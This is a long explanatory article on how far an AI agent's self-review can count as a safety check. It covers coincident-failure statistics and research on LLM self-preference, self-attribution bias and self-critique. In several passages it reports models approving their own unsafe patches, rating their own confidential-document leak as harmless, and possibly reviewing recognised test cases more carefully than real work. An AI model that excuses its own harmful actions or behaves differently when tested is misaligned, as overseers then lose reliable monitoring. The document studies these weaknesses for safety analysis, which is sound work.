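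Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and the shared faults they had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. In one case, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding can make that comparison wrong in borderline cases. Other students, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that angles of zero and 180 degrees both count. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults.

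They suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, but also that ordinary testing may remove unusual faults and leave the common ones behind. The second possibility is a problem for anyone relying on a series of checks, because if tests and an early review catch the agent's unusual mistakes, a higher proportion of the flaws left for the next reviewer will be ones that everyone tends to miss. A company should therefore measure each later check on flaws that have survived the earlier ones.

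The experiment covered only one application, with programs of about 300 to 1,000 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that they are useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and, according to Ghanem, also found many shared failures.

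### Choosing a checker with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee treated all the programmers as one population, for whom the same inputs are hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered forced diversity, in which teams deliberately use different methods to write their programs. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. If the differences are large enough, the covariance becomes negative, and the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

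Suppose the reviewer in the billing example were weak on a different quarter of the patches instead of on shared accounts, and the agent never got the rule wrong in that quarter. The agent's flaw rate and the reviewer's average miss rate would both still be 0.1, but the reviewer would catch every flawed patch.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They collected old human-written programs for three programming exercises and had 14 language models write new ones. They then paired the programs and counted a pair as failing only when both failed the same test. Pairs from a single source, human or AI, consistently failed more often than independence predicts. Pairs of one human program and one AI program usually did better than pairs of the same kind, and on one exercise some of these mixed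 pairs failed less often than independence predicts. That exercise had 3,725 test cases on which the human programs failed about 43% of the time and the commercial models' programs about 2.5%.

Mixed pairs still usually failed together far more often than independent programs would. In another exercise, where the individual programs failed on average once in 100,000 tests, a mixed pair failed 407 times less often than a single program. A pair of human programs failed 212 times less often, and a pair of AI programs 119 times. If their failures had been independent, a pair would have failed 100,000 times less often. Almeida and colleagues caution that estimates at such low failure rates are fragile, because a single remaining type of fault can dominate them. Their pairs also consist of two programs doing the same job, so the results don't show how well a person would catch mistakes in a model's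 code.

### Measuring the dependence

Ghanem proposes a single number for the dependence between a producer and a checker, the coincident-failure ratio:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the producer's own flaws ÷ miss rate on flaws from independent sources

A ratio of one means independence. A higher ratio means the checker is worse at catching this producer's flaws than other flaws, and a lower ratio means it is better. The escape rate is the producer's flaw rate times the checker's miss rate on independent flaws times the ratio.

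In the original billing example, the reviewer misses 40% of the agent's own flaws and 10% of flaws spread evenly over all patches, so the ratio is four. The escape rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.04. Out of 1,000 patches, the agent gets 100 wrong and 40 of those go live, whereas ten would if the agent and reviewer failed independently. The reviewer's risk reduction factor is therefore 2.5 instead of ten, which is too low to get credit under the plant rule.

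To measure the ratio, the company needs one collection of patches with the agent's own flaws and another with seeded flaws. Somebody has to find the agent's own flaws without relying on the reviewer. Engineers plant the seeded flaws or copy them from records of old vulnerabilities. The reviewer examines both collections, mixed with sound patches to detect whether it avoids missing flaws only by rejecting everything. Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each kind of flaw, with confidence intervals, and measuring again whenever either model changes. Ghanem's article is conceptual and reports no new measurements.

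The ratio depends on where the engineers plant the flaws. If they planted them only in patches that involve shared accounts, the reviewer would miss 40% of them, the same as for the agent's own flaws. The ratio would fall to one, but just as many flawed patches would go live. The company should therefore decide how much credit to give based on the miss rate for the agent's own flaws, wherever it can measure that directly. The ratio is more useful for correcting a miss rate that the company could measure only on planted flaws.

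A good agent may produce few flaws with which to measure the reviewer's miss rate. If the reviewer missed eight out of 20, the estimated miss rate would be 0.4, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.19 to 0.64. The reviewer's risk reduction factor could then be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5.

### How a small shared cause can dominate

Sometimes an analyst can identify the particular thing that would defeat two checks at once, such as an out-of-date access policy that both reviewers consult. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that each check misses a flaw for reasons of its own, and let q꜀ be the chance that the shared cause makes both miss it:

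chance that both miss = q꜀ + (1 − q꜀) × q₁ × q₂

If each check misses one flaw in 100 and there is no shared cause, both miss one flaw in 10,000. Adding a shared cause that makes both checks miss one flaw in 1,000 raises the figure to about 11 in 10,000, ten of them due to the shared cause. Halving each check's own miss rate, or adding a third check that consults the same policy, would still leave slightly more than ten. The company would do far better to give one reviewer a different source for the access rules.

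Shared causes of failure can be easy to overlook when the checks look different. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, separate systems monitor the beam in different ways, but some may rely on the same equipment to dump it. Sakharov (2026) argues in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that engineers therefore have to assess independence along the whole path from detecting a problem to stopping it. Two reviewers of a patch are similarly dependent if they both rely on one faulty program to act on their objections.

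Engineers who cannot list every shared cause often use a beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures that disable its whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a typical range of 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, with higher values for components that share an environment, a design or maintenance. With a beta factor of 5%, at least one in 20 of a component's failures disables its backup too, so the backup can reduce risk at most 20-fold. THERP's low level of dependence implies the same limit. The 1% to 10% range is for physical equipment, not for two AI sessions running on identical weights.

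### Flaws outside the sample

These calculations depend on flaws that somebody has already found. The people who compile the sample will miss some of the agent's flaws, and if the reviewer tends to miss the same ones, the measured ratio will be too low.

Even a perfect record supports only a limited claim. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) calculates that a protection system must handle about 4,600 demands without a failure before engineers can be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000. Showing that it fails no more than once in 10,000 takes about 46,000. By the same calculation, the reviewer would have to catch 44 of the agent's flaws in a row to support a claim that it misses no more than one in ten.

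Those numbers hold only if the test cases represent real use. Littlewood and colleagues also say that, after a fix, the cautious course is to treat a program as new and count only the tests it has passed since.

The measurements also assume that the checker behaves the same way in tests as in use. Planted flaws may look artificial, and a model that recognised them could review those patches more carefully than real ones. Its measured miss rate would then be too low, and running more tests of the same kind would not correct the error. Ghanem warns that an adversary who learns the test set can optimise against it, and recommends keeping the set confidential and changing it regularly. Even if the set were secret, a model could still recognise a test by its style.

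A model could also behave differently in a test without trying to game it. In service, the billing agent reviews a patch with the record of writing it still in its context, but a test might present the same patch as someone else's work. If that difference changes the agent's verdict, the test will give the wrong miss rate for self-review, even if it includes the right flaws.

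## How models judge work they believe is their own

A coding agent might approve a flawed patch that it wrote but reject the same patch from another source. Researchers have looked for this favouritism by having models choose between their own answers and other models' answers, and by showing a model the same work with and without signs that the model produced it.

### Merit, self-preference and self-attribution bias

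Suppose the billing company collects 100 bugs and asks the agent, for each one, to choose between its own patch and another model's. The agent chooses its own patch 70 times. If independent tests show that those 70 patches were better, the agent was right to choose them. If its patches were better for only 50 of the bugs, it chose an inferior patch of its own at least 20 times.

Those 20 choices may be a sign of self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality justifies. But the agent may have guessed because it could not tell which patch was better.

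Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. To measure it, the company would ask the agent to score one patch twice, changing only who appears to have written it, so the patch's quality couldn't explain a difference between the scores. This bias matters more for the company's safety case than a bias in comparing patches, since a reviewer normally has to decide whether a single patch is safe.

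### Recognition or familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge summaries of news articles, including summaries the models had written. GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries, and models that were better at recognising their own work also favoured it more. Further training strengthened both tendencies.

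The correlation suggests that a model might recognise its own work and judge it leniently, but there are other explanations. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, point out that a model may write in a certain style because it considers that style good. It would then favour the style no matter who had used it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed familiarity as the cause in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is how surprising a model finds a text. As a model reads, it assigns a probability p to each piece of text, given everything before it. Then:

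perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. If the model gave every piece of the text a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be four. A model writes by picking text that it considers probable, so its own writing tends to have low perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity. Such a judge would favour its own work even without recognising it, so hiding the author's name would not remove the bias.

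Lehr and colleagues tested the role of identity using word associations. They gave GPT-4o a list of good and bad words and asked it to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" next to each. On the ChatGPT website, it paired GPT with the good words and Gemini with the bad ones 98% of the time. Through the programming interface, where nothing told the model what it was, the figure was 53%, close to chance. It rose to 94% when the researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini. The preference followed the identity the model had been given. However, this task is very different from looking for a flaw in a patch.

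### How much self-preference survives a fair comparison

Later studies looked only at cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and counted how often the judge still chose it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this count exaggerates self-preference, because a model that got a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it. If it guesses between two answers, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time without favouring itself.

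Roytburg and colleagues therefore built a null model, a baseline for what the results would look like without self-preference. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and had the judge compare it with the same competing answer as before. The judge's own work is no longer in the comparison, but the question is just as hard. They then calculated:

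self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer

They applied this baseline to four earlier studies, including Panickssery's, covering 37,448 comparisons. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for example, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answer 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more than it favoured other models' wrong answers. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect.

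The correction even reversed the result for the models in Panickssery's study. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, and chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

Some bias remained, especially in larger models. On the general knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers 23 points more than other models' wrong answers, and the difference was 19 points for Qwen2.5 72B. These figures rest on only 58 and 50 questions, respectively. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting did not reliably reduce the bias, and seemed to increase it in some Qwen models.

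The baseline also has weaknesses, because one wrong answer can be worse than another, and on subjective tasks other language models decided which answer was inferior. Roytburg and colleagues got similar but noisier results when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

However, a developer who wants to credit a self-review can't dismiss the 89.6%. Llama 3.1 8B still chose its own wrong answer more than a third of the time, and a flaw that a reviewer misses through uncertainty does as much damage as one it misses through favouritism. The null model deliberately subtracts the errors that judges make because the questions they find hard to answer are also hard for them to judge. Those errors contribute to the covariance between a writer's failures and a checker's.

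### The same patch in a different turn

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the work the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. A chat model reads text divided into turns, some labelled as the user's and others as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues compared three designs:

- **Fresh context:** The patch appears in the user's turn of a new conversation, and the model scores it.
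- **Previous turn:** The patch appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a score.
- **Same turn:** The model writes the patch and scores it in a single response.

The study tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. It also varied whether the model judged its own work or someone else's, so the effect of the layout can be separated from the effect of having actually written the patch.

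In one experiment, models wrote patches for real bugs in open-source software and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests determined which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch received a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

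| Design | AUROC on the model's own patches | AUROC on another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | Not given |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The judge put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order when it scored the patch in a fresh context. That rose to 8 when the patch was in its previous turn and 11 when it wrote and scored the patch in the same turn, mainly because scores rose more for broken patches than for working ones.

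In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code, supposedly from the project's maintainers, that encouraged insecure programming. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the bad advice, and asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

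The largest swings came when models used tools. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling the model who wrote a patch had little effect. When the patch was in a fresh context, average scores typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed it to the model, to another model or to nobody. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before answering did not consistently reduce the bias.

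The layout of the conversation doesn't fully explain the effect, which was much weaker when Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the judge's previous turn. The judge seems to detect that the work is its own, which fits Panickssery's finding about recognition, but the experiments don't show how. Some models still showed the bias in a set of computer-use scenarios that the judge had not generated.

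Khullar and colleagues think the models they tested are very unlikely to be scheming, even though a model that excuses its own bad actions looks as if it is colluding with itself. Such excuses are therefore not strong evidence of scheming, and a developer who rules out deliberate scheming has not ruled out this kind of failure.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and did not test sessions with many turns. They also left out computer-use cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action. It is therefore unclear how large the bias would be after an agent has worked on a billing system for several hours.

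### Why fixed examples flatter a self-monitor

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. In Khullar's coding experiment, a developer who did this would have measured an AUROC of 0.99 for both the previous-turn and same-turn designs and had no reason to avoid either, even though both did worse on the agent's own patches.

The size of that gap is less certain than the table suggests. The paper's text says Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, but a figure caption says GPT-5 judged its own patches while Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's. If the caption is right, some of the difference between the columns could come from the change of judge. But comparisons across many pairs of models support the general pattern, since scores rose most when a model judged its own work.

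The gap matters because a company has to choose a passing score. Suppose the billing company approves every patch that scores at least seven. On the fixed examples, one broken patch in 50 gets through, which is a miss rate of 0.02 and a risk reduction factor of 50. If the agent scores its own broken patches more generously and one in five gets through, the real factor is five. The company could raise the passing score, but its results on the fixed examples wouldn't show that it needed to.

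AUROC can miss this problem even when the company tests the right patches. If the agent added three points to every score, the order of the patches and the AUROC would stay the same, but far more broken patches would reach seven. A safety case needs the miss rate at the passing score the company uses.

Khullar and colleagues found the fivefold increase by comparing two miss rates on the same model's flaws, presented in two different ways. It is not a coincident-failure ratio of five, which would compare miss rates on a producer's own flaws and on independent ones.

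Suppose an agent misses 40% of its own flaws in the conversation where it wrote them and 8% in a fresh context, a fivefold difference. If it misses 2% of independent flaws, the coincident-failure ratio is 20 in the original conversation and four in the fresh one. If it misses 8% of independent flaws, the ratios are five and one. The difference is fivefold in both cases, so the company can't use it to determine how independent a fresh session would be. The fivefold figure alone also doesn't establish the final miss rate, which could have risen from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%.

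### Newer models

The newest models in Khullar's experiments date from 2025. Several studies have since tested models from 2026, but they looked at blind grading or stated authorship and did not repeat the comparison between turns.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To remove writing style from the comparison, the study had each model choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences and write nothing. The models then scored all the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's among the best.

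Two of the judges gave similar scores to almost everything. After Chae and colleagues excluded them and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. This result counts against familiarity as a general explanation for self-preference, because each model had consistent tastes and should have found its own selections the most familiar.

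The judges scored selections labelled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. The difference went in the same direction for all ten judges. Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. When the models judged research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

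The numbers here are not far from Khullar's, even though Khullar found that stating authorship hardly matters. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and Khullar and colleagues treated differences of up to half a point out of ten as small. The tasks also differ, because no test can show whether a set of story elements is good.

Anthropic tested whether its own models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. This information raised the ratings given by Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of ten, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the company's safety report on Mythos Preview. The smaller Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism.

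A label can also make a model more willing to change its answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven models with arguments against their answers. The models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when the prompt described the argument as their own earlier reasoning. A reviewing session that receives the first session's notes labeled as its own earlier reasoning may therefore defer to them, even if it had reached a different conclusion.

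Results from benchmarks in which models graded each other are mixed. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real scientific requests, measured self-preference like this:

(judge's score for itself − judge's score for the others) − (other judges' score for it − other judges' score for the others)

The subtraction removes the effects of the judge's general strictness and the real quality of its work. Grok 4.5 scored a negligible 0.11. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge but graded its own work much less strictly, although it did not see the names of the models it was grading. It also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family, second out of nine, while the other two judges ranked Luna fourth.

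*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, found no material self-preference in Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Llama 4 Maverick. Llama seemed to favour itself at first, but only because it scored every model generously.

### Leniency in a safety benchmark

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found a measurable bias in a setting closer to safety monitoring. The benchmark tests whether models recognise requests that could endanger children and respond appropriately. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded the responses, including their own.

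Krishna-Kumar and colleagues analysed 7,489 individual verdicts, adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses failed. When the judge and the response came from the same model family, the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower (a change of −0.35 in log-odds). A judge that would reject half of the responses from another family would reject about 41% of equally bad responses from its own.

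They call this effect modest, and it did not change their overall comparison of the models. But a modest bias can matter when a safety case relies on a particular number. Suppose a judge misses 10% of another family's unacceptable responses, for a risk reduction factor of ten. If the same leniency applied to unacceptable responses, the judge would miss nearly 14% of its own family's. The factor would fall to about 7.3, too low to count as a protection layer in a chemical plant.

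### Changing the judge from inside

Researchers can also try to change how the judge processes text, rather than what it sees. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. In one method, they calculated the vector as the difference between the average activations from biased and unbiased judgments.

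The model compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5, and three other models decided which summaries were better. The best steering vectors reversed 97% of the model's unjustified choices of its own work. A prompt that told the model about its bias reversed none, and further training reversed 49%.

The vectors also reversed many correct choices. Those made by averaging overturned 87% to 93% of the judge's correct preferences for its own summary. The judge was no better at telling good work from bad, since it now voted against itself almost every time. One version of another method for making the vectors did less damage, but still overturned about half of the judge's correct choices.

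Several of the same researchers later worked on the re-analysis of self-preference, where they warned that such interventions may target the wrong cause. If most of the judge's unjustified choices came from uncertainty, a steering vector built from those choices may not isolate favouritism. The steering experiments also used one small model and one main task, so they give a developer little reason to claim that steering makes self-review safe.

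### What a fresh context repairs

Moving the patch to a new conversation is a simpler fix with better evidence. In Khullar's coding experiment, the model distinguished its own working patches from its broken ones almost perfectly when the patch appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation. A new conversation costs somewhat more because the company can't reuse the computation from the first one, and Khullar and colleagues recognise that the saving from reuse makes it tempting to ask follow-up questions in the original conversation instead.

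The billing company should also avoid telling the reviewer that the patch is its own work, since that label affects how some models judge it, and should leave out the first session's conclusions. It should measure the reviewer's miss rate on patches the agent actually wrote, using the same prompt and passing score as in service.

In a fresh context, the model may still recognise its own style in the patch. The leniency in CAREBench and K-Bench appeared even though the judges had not written the responses in the same conversation. A model trying to protect its own work could deliberately use clues such as style to identify it.

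A fresh context also doesn't give the model knowledge or skill that it lacked when it wrote the patch. If the model misread an access rule in the first session, it may misread it the same way in the second. Khullar's experiment doesn't show that the model would notice such a mistake when no test covers the rule, because the near-perfect score came from bugs that the projects' tests could detect.

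## Self-critique: what a model finds and fixes in its own output

When a billing agent reread its patch, it removed a leftover debugging line but kept the wrong access rule. A model that revises its work may also break something that was right. A safety case therefore has to count the flaws that self-critique misses and the ones it introduces, as well as the ones it fixes.

### The loop, step by step

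In self-critique, a model writes a draft, responds to a second instruction by critiquing it, and then revises it using the critique. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a loop in which a checker accepts or rejects each version and gives written feedback. The loop stops at the first acceptance or after a fixed number of rounds. The same model can serve as writer and checker. If it wrongly accepts its own first draft, the loop ends before any revision.

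An agent can gather new information when it critiques its draft, for example by running the project's tests, reading an error message or retrieving the client's contract. Researchers call the process intrinsic self-correction when the agent has only the task and its draft. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, feedback from the same model cannot supply what is missing.

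Outside information helps only with the flaws it is relevant to. For example, the billing agent's own six tests could not reveal that the agent had misread the access rule.

### Correction without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions, review their answers and try again. On a sample of 200 school maths problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89% after two. On a test of common sense, one round cut GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1%.

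Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure, but Huang and colleagues found that those studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. GPT-4's maths score rose to 97.5% under this setup, because the process ended once the model's answer was right and the model could not then change it. A developer can't do this without already knowing the answers.

Those models are now old, and later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Zhang separates two rates that a single accuracy figure hides. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils:

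change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × recovery rate) − (share right at first × harm rate)

On reading comprehension, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers (122) and changed 5.4% of its right answers (159) to wrong ones. The 5.4% was the larger number of answers because about 89% were right to begin with.

The more accurate a model is, the lower the harm rate at which self-critique breaks even. With a recovery rate of 35%, a model that is right 90% of the time breaks even at a harm rate of 3.9%, and one that is right 99% of the time breaks even at about 0.35%.

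Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, counted how many programs review fixed and how many it broke. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competitive programming problems, then reviewed their own drafts without running them. The study used hidden tests to check both the drafts and the final versions.

| Model | Failing drafts | Repaired | Working drafts broken | Failing after review | Risk reduction factor |
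|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 6 | 18 | 1.8 |

Xiang and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.7, which spent more than twice as long on its drafts, had already caught most of the errors that rereading could reveal. With only ten failing drafts, its recovery rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The review prompt always asked for a complete program, which may have encouraged needless rewriting.

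### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave an error alone because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, it had the knowledge it needed. Tsui measures the gap like this:

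blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's response ÷ success rate when it is in the user's message)

The errors ranged from the claim that 1 + 1 = 3 to mistakes that language models made in longer maths solutions. Across 14 models that do not reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the simplest errors when they came from the user, but from only 42.7% when they appeared in its own response.

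Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because the typical example in ordinary instruction-training sets contains no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". Text generated by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contains many such words. Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

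The 64.5% is therefore a poor guide to today's leading models. Tsui also warns against treating it as the rate at which models fail to correct themselves in real use. The test used errors that Tsui had planted, not mistakes the models had made. When three small models saw their own past mistakes in a user's message, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Khullar's coding experiment, in which a fresh context made a model's ratings of its own patches almost perfect, suggests that stronger models can gain much more from seeing their work in a different context.

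Reasoning models can correct themselves, but they seldom do so once they have reached an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how eight of them worked through maths problems. After a model first reached an answer, more than 90% of its further checks left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Many first answers were already right, so these figures don't show how often the models missed an error. But all the checking after the first answer raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, while taking up 17% to 48% of the text the models produced. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) likewise found that when a model gives a wrong answer without reasoning, it often gives the same answer after reasoning in full.

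### Training a model to check itself

Models can learn to check their work better. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that a model trained to write proofs tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, changed the reward so that honesty would pay:

reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

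Training rewarded the model for both the quality of its proof and the accuracy of its self-assessment. A perfect proof that the model correctly rates as perfect receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0 if the model calls it perfect, but can receive 0.24 if the model accurately describes its flaws. The trained model improved its proofs over several rounds of self-review, and expert graders gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. When it did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified real flaws in its proof.

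This is strong evidence that self-critique can work, though it took far more than one rereading. In the competition runs, the model stopped early only if a proof passed 64 separate checks. A safety case would also need an estimate of how often a flawed proof passes all 64.

Wu and Raghunathan trained a checker by having it imitate a copy of itself that could see the correct solution. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as both writer and checker. On the hardest set of science questions, the model's accuracy was 1.5% with no checking, 2.1% with untrained self-checking and 21% with the trained checker. Accuracy rose fourteenfold from no checking to the trained checker, but the failure rate fell only from 98.5% to 79%, a risk reduction factor of about 1.25. The model almost never got these questions right without checking, so the factor could be quite different on everyday work.

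A model that gets better at producing answers doesn't reliably get better at checking them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small Qwen models either to solve maths problems or to judge their own solutions, then tested them on judging another model's solutions. Training on solving left the smallest model's judging accuracy at about 46%, while training on judging raised it to 62%. For the largest of the three models, the two kinds of training gave almost the same accuracy, 69% and 70%. A developer can't assume that a new model with fewer flaws is better at finding the ones that remain.

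All three projects used outside information during training, either expert grades or known correct answers. The billing company could similarly train its agent on old permission bugs, but this would not teach the agent the terms of a new client's contract.

### Counting the benefit of training twice

Developers also use self-critique to produce training data. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles and revises them, and the developer trains the model on the revisions. In a second stage, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices determine the reward for further training.

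Like other training, this training isn't a protection layer, because its benefit is already included in the failure rate the developer measures on the trained model.

Suppose the billing agent's drafts contain 100 permission flaws per 1,000 patches, and its critiques catch 60 of them. The developer trains the agent on the corrected patches, and the new version produces 40 flaws per 1,000. The developer then adds self-critique to the safety case, citing the 60% catch rate, a risk reduction factor of 2.5, and claiming that only 16 flaws per 1,000 patches will get through.

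The figure of 40 already reflects the critiques' effect. The remaining flaws are also probably the kind the critiques missed, since the corrected patches still contained them. If the new agent's self-critique catches four of the 40, it reduces the flaws by a factor of about 1.1, and the 36 that get through are more than twice the number claimed.

When Kang and colleagues trained models on solutions with more self-checking, accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

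Wu and Raghunathan found a larger benefit from self-checking during use than from training. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve problems in a loop with its own feedback, which cut its failure rate on first attempts from 76.3% to 70.2%. Twenty rounds of self-checking then cut the rate to 60.6%. Training reduced failures by a factor of 1.09 and self-checking by a further factor of 1.16, for a combined factor of 1.26. A safety case that starts from 70.2% can count only the factor of 1.16, because that rate already includes the benefit of training.

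### When checking is easier than producing

The best argument for crediting self-critique is that a solution can be much easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this with SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must assign true or false to each variable so that a long formula comes out true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula.

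Self-correction removed about 66% of errors on SAT, averaged over five models, and never spoiled more than 2.1% of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% correct, a risk reduction factor of 3.8. On expert-level exam questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing it, Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 10.6% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%. Across the parts of a broad reasoning test, self-correction also helped more where answers were easier to verify, although other language models rated how verifiable each part was.

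A developer can reasonably expect self-critique to work on some failure modes. But the easier a property is to check, the more likely ordinary software can check it. A short program can verify a solution to a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem without error, and a text search can find leftover debugging lines. Self-critique is most useful for flaws that are obvious to a reader but hard to write a rule for, such as an error message that reveals too much.

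The billing agent's mistake is harder to catch, because a reviewer can easily check the patch only if they know the right access rule. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten current models on a similar problem. Each reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, in matched pairs that answered the same request. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Most of the code came from other models, so leniency towards their own work can't explain much of the result. The reviewers lacked the information that would have exposed the wrong assumption.

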